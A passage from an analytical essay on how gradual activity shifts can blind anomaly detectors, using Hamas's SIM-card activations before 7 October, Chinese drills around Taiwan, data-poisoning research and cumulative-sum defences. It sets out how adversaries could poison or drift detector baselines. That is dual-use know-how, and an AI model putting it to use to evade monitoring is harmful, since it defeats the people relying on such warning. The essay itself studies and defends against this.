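Israel's Channel 14 first revealed the activations four months after the attack. The army and the Shin Bet rejected a published claim that 1,000 cards had come on at once. They said the signs they received involved dozens of cards, which had also come on during earlier incidents. The Jerusalem Post could not establish whether the number was in the dozens or the hundreds, and heard hints of more than one round of activations. Ynetnews' later report, *Hamas used emoji code ahead of Oct. 7 attack, report reveals*, also puts the number in the dozens.

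| Account | When the cards came on | How many | Earlier activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shin Bet summary, in Michigan Public | Gradually, from the evening of 5 October until about 4:30 a.m. on 7 October | 45 | A similar number a year before |
| JNS | About 45 devices by 5 October, others at about 9 p.m. on 6 October; a report of dozens at 2:45 a.m. | Dozens | Similar tests the year before |
| Ilnai | Together, on the evening of 6 October | Dozens, far more than before | Training exercises |
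| Ynetnews | 9 p.m. on 6 October | Dozens, some of them Israeli | Every few weeks |
| The Jerusalem Post | Early on 7 October, possibly in several rounds | Dozens or hundreds | The same dozens, in earlier incidents |

Dozens is the better-supported figure, though most of the support comes from the agencies that had to explain why they did not act. Some of the conflicts over timing may come from mixing up when the cards came on, when the Shin Bet noticed and when it told others. The timing still matters because it affects how visible the sign was. A program counting new activations per hour might miss forty-five cards spread over a day and a half, which is little more than one an hour, but forty-five at once would be hard to overlook.

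The disagreement about earlier activations matters more. If the analyst in the depot example started from a 1 in 10 chance, one harmless precedent would lower it only to 9%. A harmless activation every three weeks for a year would lower it to just under 4%. So the Ynetnews version makes the reasoning that night much easier to defend than the Shin Bet's summary does. Ilnai's version makes it harder to defend, because the earlier cases were a poor guide if the number was far larger than before and the area wider.

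Comparing an activity with the same weeks of the previous year allows for seasonal habits, but it assumes that the previous year's activity was harmless. Israel had obtained versions of Hamas's invasion plan in 2018 and 2022. If the activation in 2022 was part of a rehearsal for that plan, a close match a year later was reason for more concern.

### Other reasons for calm that night

Besides precedent, another source of reassurance was the formal list that the army's Southern Command had of signs that should appear together before a Nukhba raid. Ilnai reports that the key item was the commandos' phones. Analysts expected the men to approach the border through tunnels, where their phones would lose signal. That night the phones stayed in range, and their owners seemed to be following their normal routine.

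The routine was real, because lower-ranking fighters did not receive the order until about 4:00 a.m. They then crossed the border above ground, carrying their phones. Even with a perfectly clean baseline, a pattern-of-life detector could not have found a change in their behaviour before they knew of any reason to change it, so repeated alarms played no part in this failure.

Israeli officers also held beliefs about Hamas that resembled the concept of 1973. A non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, argued that Hamas's training was a rehearsal for a large invasion. The intelligence officer of the Gaza Division, the force guarding the border, called this scenario "imaginary" and the exercises showmanship. As with the Egyptian crossings, officers took rehearsals held in plain view as evidence that nothing serious would follow.

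One night in 2023, a few months earlier, the division's commander, Brigadier General Avi Rosenfeld, expected an attack and put the whole sector on high alert, with special forces in ambush positions and helicopters and drones overhead. No attack came. On the night of 6 October he knew about the SIM cards but did not raise the alert. Ilnai suggests the reason was his reliance on reassuring assessments from military intelligence and the Shin Bet, rather than the earlier alert. No one appears to know whether that alert was mistaken or had discouraged a real attack.

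### Whether Hamas meant to create the precedent

The Shin Bet's message from the night and its later summary show that earlier activations lowered its concern, but not that Hamas staged them for that purpose. Ilnai reports that Hamas did not know Israeli intelligence treated the cards as a warning sign. If so, Hamas had no reason to use them to accustom Israel to false alarms. Equipment tests and rehearsals would have produced the same pattern of activations. Egypt's planners did intend the exercise as cover, though it is less clear how much each earlier exercise and call-up was due to that plan.

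If analysts had labelled the 2022 activation harmless and a ranking program had trained on that label, the program would have rated the next activation lower, whether or not Hamas wanted it to. There is no public evidence that this happened. The Shin Bet's monitoring detected the cards coming on, and people rather than a program decided that they had seen it before.

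## Chinese exercises around Taiwan and the use of AI for warning

In the Israeli cases, people judged the activity to be familiar. Admiral Samuel Paparo, a senior American commander in the Pacific, has proposed using software to help make such judgments. China claims self-governed Taiwan as its territory and has never renounced the use of force. Its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), operate around the island almost every day. Paparo argues that Chinese exercises have grown so large that one could hide the start of an attack, and that AI could help distinguish an exercise from an attack.

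### A rise, a plateau and a fall

In a February 2025 speech reported in Defense One's *China is rehearsing for war, Indo-Pacific commander says*, Paparo said the PLA's summer exercises involved one brigade in 2021, six in 2022 and 42 in 2024, when 150 navy vessels and 200 amphibious assault craft also took part. Brigade numbers are a loose guide to ability. In *Beyond Chinese Ferry Tales*, Dahm (2024) judged from the 2023 exercises that the PLA still had limited ability to use civilian ferries and cargo ships in a major assault on Taiwan.

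Taiwan's defence ministry publishes daily counts of Chinese military aircraft and ships around the island. *Military Implications of PLA Aircraft Incursions in Taiwan’s Airspace 2024* (Ma and Tang, 2025) uses these counts to show that the number of flights detected rose by only 8% in 2024, from 4,711 to 5,105. The number that crossed the middle of the strait rose by 80%, from 1,703 to 3,070.

Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking China's Increased Military Activities in the Indo-Pacific in 2025*, counted 3,764 flights into Taiwan's air defence identification zone in 2025, 22.4% more than the year before. Taiwan monitors aircraft that enter this zone, which extends beyond its own airspace. Most of the growth was sudden. The monthly average more than doubled after President William Lai took office in May 2024 and then stayed high.

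The number of aircraft fell in 2026. Monthly totals in *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update* (Connell, 2026) add up to 2,558 flights from January to November, or about 233 a month. The Tribune's *China flexes its military muscles around Taiwan* puts the 2025 total at 5,317, or 443 a month. *Strait Snapshot, January 2026 Update* (Connell and Walberg, 2026) found that the January total was 21% lower than a year earlier. Taiwan Security Monitor, the George Mason University project that publishes these updates, found that the September total was 43% lower than a year earlier, and November's was 27% lower.

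| Monthly figure | January 2022 to April 2024 | May 2024 to December 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft entering the zone | about 139 | 319 | 202 |
| Navy ships reported | 156 (from August 2022) | 221 | about 230 |
| Coast guard and other official ships | not published | about 24 | 79 |

In November, the busiest month of 2026 for aircraft, fewer entered the zone than the 209 in the quietest month of the previous period. Navy ships were as numerous as before, though November was also their busiest month of the year. If Connell counts official ships the same way as Lin and colleagues, these had become far more common, with 165 reported in October. *今年單日新高！49架出海31架越線 西南延伸至東部外海* (吳, 2026), a report for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, also describes fewer aircraft and more official ships. A detector that added all these counts into one index would have recorded mainly a decline.

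The reason for the fall is uncertain. Flights had already become slightly less frequent in late 2025. Lin and colleagues suggest that this may reflect a temporary adjustment to relations between Washington, Beijing and Taipei, a shift towards training in distant seas, or the effect of purges among senior officers. Any of these could have continued into 2026.

### One exercise with a name and one without

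At about 7:30 a.m. on 29 December 2025, the PLA announced an exercise called Justice Mission 2025, and about an hour later it said that simulated strikes were under way. Taiwan counted 130 aircraft that day. *Creeping Closer*, by Reed, Connell and Walberg, describes 27 rockets landing in the waters north and south of the island on the second day, some closer than in any earlier live-fire drill. Five of the eight exercise zones overlapped Taiwan's territorial waters, but no Chinese ship entered them. The PLA rehearsed a blockade, and Beijing presented the exercise as punishment for an $11.1 billion American arms sale.

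Chinese state media called the exercise a "cold start", meaning it began without visible preparation. Taiwan's defence ministry replied that its intelligence agencies had noticed irregular activity several days earlier. If so, the monitoring worked, but noticing preparations is not enough to establish their purpose, because preparations for a real blockade might have looked much the same at that stage.

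In early November 2026 China held a larger exercise at sea without announcing it. AsiaOne's *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say* (2026) cites a senior Taiwanese security official who said that more than 100 navy and coast guard vessels had gathered across the region, and that the drills included simulated attacks on Taiwan's cities. Little of this appeared in Taiwan's daily ship count, which was six navy ships on 2 November and never exceeded 12 that month, presumably because most of the fleet was farther out. The daily aircraft count, however, reached 49 on 2 November, the highest figure of the year.

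Sources disagree even on how many aircraft crossed the median line of the strait that day. The headline of 吳's report gives 31, but its text says that 31 entered the zone and only one crossed the line. Connell found no crossings in the ministry's reports. A program that used crossings as a feature could therefore have been trained on a count of 31, one or zero, depending on the source.

### What Paparo asked for and what exists

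Paparo first made his case in 2024, when he led the US Pacific Fleet and was the nominee to command all American forces in the region. Breaking Defense's *‘Constant stare’* reports that he told a technology conference China would soon have a force big enough for a major operation at sea "under a fig-leaf of exercise". By February 2025, he thought China was "very close" to that point, according to the Taipei Times. Breaking Defense compares the rising pressure to the frog in slowly heated water, the story that also gave the poisoning attack on network coordinates its name.

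Paparo proposes using large numbers of cheap drones and robot ships to watch Chinese forces continuously, and AI to search the data for anomalies in seconds, which takes analysts hours or days. This would help with the volume of data. But Paparo also says that commanders can no longer infer intentions from where Chinese forces are, and much of what a drone records is where forces are. Continuous surveillance would add most if it covered things that differ between an exercise and an attack, such as the ammunition loaded onto ships.

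According to reports of his two speeches, he was asking for a system, not describing one already in service. Armed forces rarely publicise their warning tools, so a lack of announcements would be little evidence either way. Ocon (2026), in *Weekly Security Review*, lists the contents of the Taiwanese government's proposed special defence budget of about $40 billion. They include AI-enabled decision support and software for sharing intelligence quickly, but the list does not specify whether either is meant for warning. A rival opposition plan kept five weapons purchases but no AI. Chao and Bresnick (2026), in *Taiwan’s Tech Hurdles Threaten Military Capability and Potential Coalition Defense*, wrote in July that Taiwan's military was only in the early stages of adopting AI.

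### The same month, scored twice

Under the truck depot's rule, which has a threshold of 3 standard deviations, the result depends heavily on the training period. Monthly flight totals for January to November 2026 average 233, with a standard deviation of 42, so a detector trained on them would raise an alert at about 359 flights. It would give September 2025, which had 444 flights, a score of 5. A detector trained on 2025 would give the same month a score close to zero, because the monthly average that year was 443.

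If operators retrain on the quieter year, a sudden return to the 2025 level will look alarming again, but a climb spread over several years will raise the baseline with it. Kloft and Laskov's ceiling gives no protection here because it relies on harmless data from other sources, and the PLA supplies all of these observations.

### Many exercises and no invasion

To train a program to sort Chinese activity into exercises and attacks, a service would usually need examples of both, and China has never invaded Taiwan. A program that labelled everything an exercise would have been right every time so far. Developers could measure how often a better program raised false alarms, but not how often it would miss an attack.

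The exercises support only weak conclusions about risk. Reed and colleagues count Justice Mission 2025 as the fifth major joint exercise since 2022, and none of the five turned into an attack. If each exercise had the same independent chance of becoming an attack, that chance could be as high as 45% and all five would still end without one about one time in twenty. The PLA also flies smaller "joint combat readiness patrols", of which Taiwan announced four in November 2026. By the same test, a year of four patrols a month without an attack would lower the upper limit to 6% per patrol.

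Hardly anyone believes the risk is near 45%, but that confidence rests on judgements about Chinese politics and the losses a war would bring. The assumption of a constant chance is also wrong, as in the example of the army convoys, because an attack would follow from a new decision.

An anomaly detector needs no examples of invasion, because it learns what exercises look like and flags anything else. But the PLA keeps adding new activities to its exercises. Justice Mission 2025 included the closest live fire to Taiwan so far and the first use of a Type 075 amphibious assault ship in such an exercise. A sensitive detector would have flagged both, but after retraining on that exercise it would treat them as normal.

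Developers could borrow examples from elsewhere. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 from positions it had previously used for drills (The Washington Times, 2025), but that was a different army attacking mainly over land. Developers could also simulate a Chinese attack. *The Taiwan scenarios 2*, from the Australian think tank ASPI, draws warning signs from a wargame of four operations: subversion, a quarantine enforced by the coast guard, a naval blockade and an invasion. A model trained on such simulations would learn what their designers expect an attack to look like. The simulations might be useful for checking whether a detector notices the expected signs, but they would not show whether those expectations are right.

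### Signs that an exercise also produces

Surges of aircraft and warships accompany every major exercise, so a surge alone is not enough to tell an exercise from an attack. Civilian shipping is becoming a less reliable sign too. An invasion would need civilian ships because the navy has too few landing ships for a full assault, but Dahm describes civilian vessels as a regular part of the yearly landing exercises. The Japan Times (2025) carried an investigation that tracked six car ferries and six deck cargo ships to a beach in Guangdong province in August 2025, where some of them practised landings.

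The Straits Times' *Chinese military tests new Taiwan landing tactics in coastal drills* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the PLA spent weeks linking civilian vessels into a floating bridge in a bay in Fujian, the province that faces Taiwan. According to 黃 (2026), in *路透：共軍串8艘民船 拼800公尺浮橋*, crews repeatedly assembled and took apart the bridge, which consisted of eight vessels and was about 800 metres long. The company that analysed the satellite images saw no purpose-built bridging equipment, so an analyst watching for such equipment would have missed the drill.

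An anonymous security official told Reuters that the exercise was routine but later in the year than usual. Taiwan had reported landing drills in the same bay in September 2023 and September 2024. A detector with a separate baseline for each month would have flagged the November drill, which would have been a false positive if the official was right.

Other preparations are so expensive or disruptive that exercises seldom include them. Culver (2022), who spent 35 years as a CIA analyst and manager, lists such preparations in *How We Would Know When China Is Preparing to Invade Taiwan*.

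| Sign | Expected time before an invasion | Does it also occur without one? |
|---|---|---|
| Surge in production of missiles and other munitions | At least a year | An arms build-up could also cause it |
| Halt to discharges from the armed forces | Six to twelve months | Yes, China did this in 2007 |
| Halt to most regular training, with maintenance of nearly all major equipment | Three to six months | Not stated |
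| National mobilisation, including seizure of civilian ships | At least three or four months | Not since 1979, though at least one province has rehearsed it |
| Tighter capital controls and a freeze on foreign assets | Near term | A financial crisis could also bring capital controls |
| Field hospitals near ports, blood drives, fuel pipeline units | Not stated | Rarely |

Culver's estimates are an expert's forecast, because China has not fought a major war since 1979. Some of the signs are also ambiguous. The halt to discharges in 2007 put pressure on Taiwan before an election, and no war followed. A leaked recording of a mobilisation exercise in Guangdong in 2022 covered hundreds of thousands of people and almost 1,000 ships. Culver thinks such drills probably take place every year. The recording does not show how many of those people and ships actually moved, which would distinguish a planning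 exercise from a real mobilisation.

If Culver is right about the halt to training, activity around Taiwan could drop a few months before an invasion, and a program that looks for increases in aircraft counts would raise fewer alerts. The decline in 2026 does not fit this pattern well, because the patrols continued and the navy staged one of its largest deployments in November. Still, the possibility means that a low count alone should not reassure anyone. Activity also drops around political events. Taiwan detected no aircraft on 28 November 2026, the day of its local elections, and only about four a day during the week of an international summit in China.

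A pattern-of-life detector would train on movement data, which lacks most of the signs in the table. A model cannot learn the importance of a nationwide mobilisation that never occurs in its data, so analysts have to name such signs in advance. Software could then look for them, for example by searching provincial newspapers for blood drives or satellite images for field hospitals.

Some analysts also treat political language as a warning indicator. Janes' *China very likely to balance coercive rhetoric against Taiwan with positive messaging* (2026) bases a warning report on questions such as whether Chinese narratives call for the removal of Taiwan's government or dehumanise its people. Walberg, writing alongside Ocon, also argues that counting aircraft and ships is no longer enough. But exercises affect political language too. One poster for Justice Mission 2025 showed arrows striking green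 worms, a common symbol for the ruling party's supporters, on a map of Taiwan, while officials insisted that the Taiwanese people were not the target.

### How much warning depends on the operation

Experts disagree about how long the preparations would take. Defense Priorities' *The red flags that will tell us when China’s actually ready to* (2024) quotes its Asia director, Lyle Goldstein, saying that China could assemble its civilian ships into invasion fleets within days because its ports are full of them. Thompson, an analyst quoted by The Washington Times, accepts that regular drills could disguise a surprise strike but thinks China could not hide the mobilisation for a large amphibious invasion.

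These views conflict less than they seem to, because ships might gather in days while munitions, medical support and protection against sanctions take months. If Goldstein is right, ship movements would give less warning, but the other preparations would still give some unless China's leaders chose to attack without them, which would be very risky.

The case for long warning is much weaker for smaller operations. Culver himself notes that China could seize islands near its coast, blockade ports or restrict trade. The security official quoted by Reuters thought the floating-bridge drill was practice for capturing a small island quickly. ASPI expects a quarantine to begin with coast guard ships gathering near Taiwan's southern ports, disguised as an exercise. The recent growth in official ships has made such a gathering less unusual.

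An exercise like Justice Mission 2025 would already put ships and aircraft in roughly the right places for a blockade. The clearest signs of a blockade might be that they stop merchant ships or do not return to base, but both appear only after the blockade has begun. Even in the real exercise, it was unclear when the forces were due to leave, because the warning zones expired on 30 December but the PLA did not announce the end until 4 p.m. the next day.

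### Deliberate conditioning or a side effect

Some observers think China is raising the level of activity so that people stop reacting to it. The Tribune calls the routine activity a norm that China has deliberately tried to create, and Walberg says China is conditioning audiences to accept pressure as lawful and inevitable. Both claims are mainly about political acceptance. Showing military conditioning, as in Egypt's 1973 exercises, would require evidence that Chinese planners want to dull Taiwan's warning system before an attack, but these accounts infer China's purpose from its behaviour and propaganda.

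Ma and Tang offer a more ordinary explanation, that the PLA is training harder. Days with the highest aircraft counts became more frequent in April 2024, before Lai took office, which suggests the increase was already planned. They also thought the air force opposite Taiwan was near its peacetime limit, and predicted no substantial increase in flights in 2025. By The Tribune's count, the total rose by only 4%. Tang repeated the argument in TaiwanPlus' *Why Does China Intrude Into Taiwan's Air Defense Identification Zone?*, saying that training for a conflict over Taiwan was probably the main cause of that year's record activity.

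Signalling explains other parts of the record. Reed and colleagues see the big exercises as punishment for particular American and Taiwanese actions, and conclude that they serve more to wear down confidence than to prepare for an immediate invasion. Exercises that Beijing announces as stern warnings are meant to attract attention, which fits poorly with an attempt to make observers stop noticing. The unannounced drills of November fit conditioning better, although the Taiwanese official who described them compared China to a robber who shows a bank teller his gun without setting off the alarm. On that reading, Beijing wanted Taipei to notice and other governments not to respond.

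The drop in activity in 2026 is also some evidence against a sustained effort to raise the baseline, because it lowered the level observers had come to expect. Training and signalling together explain more of the record than conditioning does, but the motives can coexist. Ma and Tang list political pressure and intimidation alongside training.

As with innocent drift, the motive makes little difference to a detector, because the flight totals are the same either way. China could also exploit the effect without having planned it. If its leaders decided on an attack in 2028, they could take advantage of whatever activity foreign analysts and their software had come to treat as normal after years of exercises.

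The motive for the exercises could still affect which warning signs remain useful. A military that only wants to train has little reason to hold blood drives or disrupt its own economy, so those signs would stay useful. Planners who were deliberately conditioning their opponents might rehearse some of them too, if they could afford it.

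## What a gradual shift demands of the watched group

An outsider can rarely prove that a group set out to shift a baseline, but can more easily judge whether the group was capable of it. A planned shift requires some knowledge of the monitoring, months of extra activity, and people who stick to the plan. A national army can manage most of this by training in the open, while a small covert group would struggle with nearly all of it.

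### Working without sight of the detector

Much of the research on poisoning, including Kloft and Laskov's theorems, assumes that the attacker knows the detector. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) does so to measure the strongest possible threat, which shows how bad an attack could be but not how many groups could carry it out. In *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020), Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai argue that the assumption is realistic because state-sponsored groups commonly attack industrial plants, but that argument does not extend to groups without state backing.

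*FRAME* (2025), a method for assessing attacks on machine learning, lists retraining frequency, feedback from the model and knowledge of the training data among the factors that determine how feasible an attack is. Outsiders can guess some of this for pattern-of-life monitoring, since it is widely known that ships broadcast their positions and firms sell phone locations. They are much less likely to know which records a service uses or how long its update window is.

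Researchers disagree about how much it matters if attackers don't know the model they are attacking. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND report by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues on hiding objects from military AI, concludes that such attacks are mostly infeasible, partly because they require so much knowledge. The report's own experiment gives that reason little support. Altered images cut a simple classifier's accuracy from 73% to 8% when the attacker knew everything about it, and to 18% when the attacker knew neither its design nor its training data. But the experiment attacked a model that was already trained. The water-plant attackers had to poison the training data, and they failed against an unfamiliar type of network.

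Ignorance of the detector matters most when a group wants the detector to accept one particular unusual act. It matters less for a general rise in activity, which lifts any baseline that operators compute from recent counts.

The group also has to proceed without knowing whether anyone has noticed. Silence could mean that the detector raised no alert, that an analyst dismissed one, or that an intelligence service is watching and does not want to show it. A covert group may get no feedback until one of its members is arrested. An army gets some, because its opponents call up reservists or protest. China can also read Taiwan's daily counts of detected aircraft and ships, though these do not show how Taiwanese analysts interpreted the activity.

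Zhang and colleagues also argue, more convincingly, that simpler methods often work better. In one of their tests, crude interference with recordings cut a speaker-recognition program's accuracy from 82% to 32%, while an elaborate attack cut it only to 70%. A state that can break into the opponent's computers could attack the AI system that way instead. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) judges that, for attackers with access, ordinary cyber attacks on AI systems are often more practical than mathematical ones. A group might also stay within its existing routine, much as HAYSTAC's simulation teams try to produce movement that looks normal. An analyst who suspects a planned shift should therefore ask why the group would have chosen such a slow method.

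### The cost of looking busy

In the example with the invented detector, activity rose over 60 days and ended 60 units above its original level of 100. The first 59 days used 1,770 extra units, or about 30 for every unit that went unnoticed on the last day. If activity drops back to 100, the baseline loses half of its rise in about two weeks, so any delay to the operation requires more extra activity to maintain the shift.

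Taiwan's armed forces estimate that China spent about 152 billion yuan ($21.25 billion) on military activity in the region in 2024. StratNews Global gives this as roughly 9% of China's reported military spending, up from 7% in 2023. Lee and Blanchard (2025), in *Exclusive-Taiwan estimates China spent 40% more on Pacific drills last year*, explain that the researchers tracked aircraft and ships and worked out the cost of fuel and other expenses. Reuters could not confirm the result, and experts told it that the method was feasible but involved some guesswork, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

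Even if the estimate is right, it is far above the cost of shifting a baseline, because it includes salaries and repairs, many of which China would pay for anyway, and covers waters as distant as the South China Sea. Exercises also train an army, so if they make an opponent less alert, that effect may cost almost nothing extra. A covert group that makes unnecessary journeys for six months gets little from them besides a shifted baseline.

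### Keeping people in step

Suppose each of 20 people has a 1% chance per week of triggering an alert. Each person has a 77% chance of getting through 26 weeks without one, but the chance that all 20 do is about 0.5%. Twenty harmless people with the same alert rate would trigger alerts just as often, and a service with thousands of false alerts might ignore all of these. The greater danger is that 20 routines begin to change in the same month, which an analyst could notice if something already linked the members.

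Planning a gradual shift requires members of the group to contact each other, and that contact leaves evidence. *Network Detection Theory and Performance* (2013) suggests that covert networks may be easiest to detect during occasional bursts of communication. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the plotters held meetings that connected distant parts of their network, and those links then went dormant. A group planning a gradual shift would need much of this contact at the start, before any baseline had moved.

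Contact between members also puts the others at risk if one is caught. *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) describes a model that calculates how much of a network stays hidden after investigators discover one member. If ten people are all in touch with one another and investigators find every contact of the person they catch, nobody stays hidden. Fewer links reduce this risk but make it harder to share information.

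A gradual shift needs both a long run-up and close coordination, but long preparation may make coordination harder. *Analyzing covert social network foundation behind terrorism disaster* (2007) summarises a study by Morselli, who suggested that terrorists with more time before an attack organise themselves more for security than for efficient communication. *Localism as Secrecy* (2020), a study of how ISIS recruited foreign fighters, describes a related trade-off, in which pressure to operate secretly leads to small cells with fewer recruits. None of this research tested baseline shifting. The September 2001 network is known only because investigators reconstructed it afterwards, and groups that nobody discovered might have organised themselves differently.

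The important difference between groups is whether they can act openly on a large scale. An army can order thousands of people to turn up every Tuesday without telling them why. In 1973 Egypt kept the reason for its orders from most of its officers, so only a few people had to keep the secret. Hamas was not a state, but it governed Gaza and could train its fighters in plain view.

### Explanations that have to fit the records

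Real activity usually leaves consistent traces, but the explanation for it is harder to fake. If the depot's managers claim to have new customers, there should also be invoices, payments and deliveries. An army on exercise has a true explanation for its movements, even if its commanders have a second purpose.

A covert group would need an innocent reason for its new routine that holds up for months, and the routine would add to the records an investigator can check. Weekly visits to an unfamiliar warehouse leave 26 stays in a phone's location history over half a year, compared with one for a single visit, and each stay may show who else was there.

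Contradictions help a service only if someone compares the sources. Zhang and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of sensor, but also describe how such a system can fail. In 2018 an experimental Uber car with cameras, radar and laser sensors killed a pedestrian in Arizona. In the last 5.6 seconds, its software changed its classification of her at least six times and discarded the record of her movement each time, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. An intelligence service could make a similar mistake if its phone, satellite and financial records went to separate teams that never compared them.

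### What rehearsals reveal

Repeated activity shows the opponent what a force can do. Officials told Reuters that Taiwan's earlier study of Chinese military spending was partly meant to gauge the gap between Beijing's intentions and its capabilities (Taipei Times, 2024). *Enemy Threats and R.O.C. Armed Forces Preparedness* (2025), from Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense, presents long-endurance surveillance drones and combining intelligence from several sources as responses to Chinese activity. A ministry seeking money for drones has reason to describe them that way, but the response is plausible. Israel also set up a new armoured division during the alert of May 1973. No attack came then, but the new division left Israel stronger when Egypt later attacked.

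Exposure harms the rehearsing side only if the opponent takes the rehearsals seriously, which some Israeli officers did not in 1973 or 2023.

### When to use up a surprise

In *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979), the political scientist Robert Axelrod studied why someone who could surprise an opponent might hold back. He considered resources such as double agents, broken codes and sudden changes in standard procedure. A sudden change in procedure is the closest of these to conditioning, as when an army that has always gone home after its exercises attacks instead. Using such a resource may reveal it, so its holder has to decide whether the present occasion is worth losing it or a more important one may come later.

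Axelrod proposes setting a threshold and using the resource only when the stakes are at least that high. He illustrates this with a die, and his figures fit the following game. The player has a deception that works only once, and each roll sets the stakes of one event. If the player uses the deception, they win twice the number rolled, in dollars, and the game ends. If they hold it back, they lose the number rolled and roll again.

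| Lowest roll on which the player uses the deception | Average result |
|---|---|
| 1 | $7.00 |
| 2 | $7.80 |
| 3 | $8.25 |
| 4 | $8.00 |
| 5 | $6.00 |
| 6 | −$3.00 |

The best policy is to wait for a 3 or higher. The rolls from 3 to 6 average 4.5, so using the deception pays $9 on average. The player first skips half a roll on average, at an average cost of $1.50 per skipped roll, so the policy is worth $8.25. On a roll of 2, using the deception pays $4, while waiting is worth $8.25 − $2 = $6.25. On a 3, using it pays $6, while waiting is worth $5.25.

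Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, extended the model to resources that might survive being used. *S* is the chance that the resource still works in the next period if its holder uses it now, and *P* is the chance if the holder waits. A discount factor *w* makes later gains worth less than immediate ones, and *V* is the value of having the resource. Using it now is worth the current stakes plus *wSV*, while waiting is worth *wPV*. The holder should therefore use it when

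current stakes ≥ *w* × (*P* − *S*) × *V*

Waiting makes most sense when using the resource is likely to destroy it, when it otherwise lasts well, and when very high stakes are rare. If the stakes are always the same, it is best to use the resource at once. Axelrod and Iliev suggest that this may apply to a terrorist organisation bent on causing harm. If so, it has less reason than a government to spend months preparing a surprise. Their four past cases illustrate the model but do not test it.

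In this model, a long calm can be weak evidence that an army is not waiting to attack. Suppose one army only ever trains, while another is waiting for a crisis serious enough to justify war. In quiet years, both send their troops home after every exercise, so even twenty such exercises give the watcher no reason to favour either explanation. Only exercises held during a serious crisis help to distinguish the two armies, because the second might then have attacked. If two of twenty exercises took place in a crisis, those two provide nearly all the evidence, and even that evidence is weak if the army was waiting for a more serious crisis.

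Axelrod warns that leaders may be overconfident about predicting their opponents just when the stakes become large. He also argues that better observation technology may increase the potential for deception. This could happen because a watcher relies more on a long, detailed record, even if all of it comes from times when the opponent had little to gain.

The model fits planned military operations imperfectly, because Axelrod assumes that the holder cannot control the stakes, whereas a government that starts a war helps to create them. In the die game, waiting for a 6 is a losing policy because of the cost of skipped rolls. A group that had to pay for extra activity purely to keep a baseline high would face similar pressure to act early or give up, but an army that needs the exercises anyway can wait for years.

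### Shifts that nobody planned

These demands probably make deliberate, gradual baseline shifting by small covert groups too difficult to matter. The Channel Dash, the 1973 war and the attack from Gaza all involved large organised forces, and even in those cases the evidence of deliberate conditioning is uneven.

These difficulties make it less likely that someone planned a given shift, but they do not make the detector more sensitive after one has happened. Once the truck depot's baseline has adapted to new business averaging 30 trucks a day, a convoy that brings one day's total to 40 will pass undetected, even though nobody at the depot knows about the detector. Operators cannot avoid this by refusing to retrain. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai cite an earlier study of two sets of recordings from the same industrial test plant, in which natural drift made a detector trained on the older data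 useless.

A group that benefits from such a shift does not need months of extra activity. It may not even need to know about the shift, just as Hamas reportedly did not know that its SIM cards were a warning sign.

Unplanned growth hides an operation only by chance. If 5% of depots have recently grown enough to hide a convoy, and growth is unrelated to preparing an operation, only 5% of the depots that prepare one will benefit. The watcher faces a greater risk when the organisation causing the drift might also exploit it later, as China could with its exercises around Taiwan. That organisation would not have to do anything extra to make its activity familiar, or learn anything about the opponent's software.

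## How a gradual shift can be detected or limited

A planned shift and an accidental one can leave identical records, so a service has to notice that its baseline has moved before it asks why. The easiest way to notice is to save an old copy of the baseline and keep comparing new activity with it.

### A reference that stays put

The invented detector's baseline followed activity up from 100 by 1 a day, and no alert sounded. A fixed reference, which is the same baseline frozen at 100, would have raised one on day 21. A cumulative-sum test is quicker because it adds up deviations that are each too small to matter. Every day it takes the amount by which activity exceeds the reference, subtracts an allowance for ordinary variation, and adds the result to a running total that cannot fall below zero. With an allowance of 5, the rule is

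new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + activity − 100 − 5)

and the alarm sounds when the total passes 40.

| Day | Activity | Added that day | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 105 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 106 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 108 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 110 | 5 | 15 |
| 12 | 112 | 7 | 28 |
| 13 | 113 | 8 | 36 |
| 14 | 114 | 9 | 45 (alarm) |

On day 14 activity is 114, which would not trigger a plain limit of 120. The cumulative sum's advantage over the plain limit grows as the rise gets slower. At 0.1 a day, the plain limit raises an alarm on day 201 and the cumulative sum on day 78, when activity is still below 108.

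Random variation causes few false positives in the cumulative sum test. If daily activity is independent from day to day and normally distributed around 100 with a standard deviation of 10, the test gives about one false positive a year, compared with about eight for a simple daily limit of 120.

Most of the protection comes from the fixed reference. If an operator runs the same cumulative sum against the detector's moving baseline, it still catches the rise of 1 a day, on day 17. But when activity rises by a quarter of a unit a day, the moving baseline trails it by less than 5. The allowance cancels that gap, so the total never rises above zero. Against the fixed reference, the same rise sets off the alarm on day 38.

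The best recent support for this comes from research on computer networks. In *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis*, Michel, Khan and colleagues (2026) score how stable each feature of network traffic is. One measure compares each state of the feature with the previous state, and another compares later states with the first. The first measure misses a slow, steady drift, but the second detects it as it accumulates. An abrupt change that then settles shows up clearly in the first measure and only weakly in the second, so the score uses whichever measure shows less stability.

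In one of their tests on real traffic, attack detectors using features chosen partly by this score still had 60% of their initial performance in the last interval, compared with 38% for detectors using the basic features. The test does not isolate the effect of the fixed starting point, because the chosen features also included new measures of the network's structure. They also used the score only to select stable features, not to raise alarms. Michel and colleagues warn that a feature's meaning can change while its distribution stays the same, and this problem affects fixed references too. If a depot kept sending out 20 trucks a day but for a new purpose, no test on the number of trucks would detect the change.

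Suppose a haulage firm's activity rises by 1 a day because its business is growing. The alarm sounds on day 14, as before. It also sounds six days after a harmless, permanent step from 100 to 112. Because the reference is fixed, the alarm continues until somebody decides that the new level is normal.

The main drawback of a fixed reference is having to make that decision. Replacing the reference automatically, say every 90 days, would avoid it, but the test would then no longer count the rise from earlier quarters. Activity could climb by about 0.08 a day, or roughly 30 units a year, without ever triggering the test.

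### Several time spans

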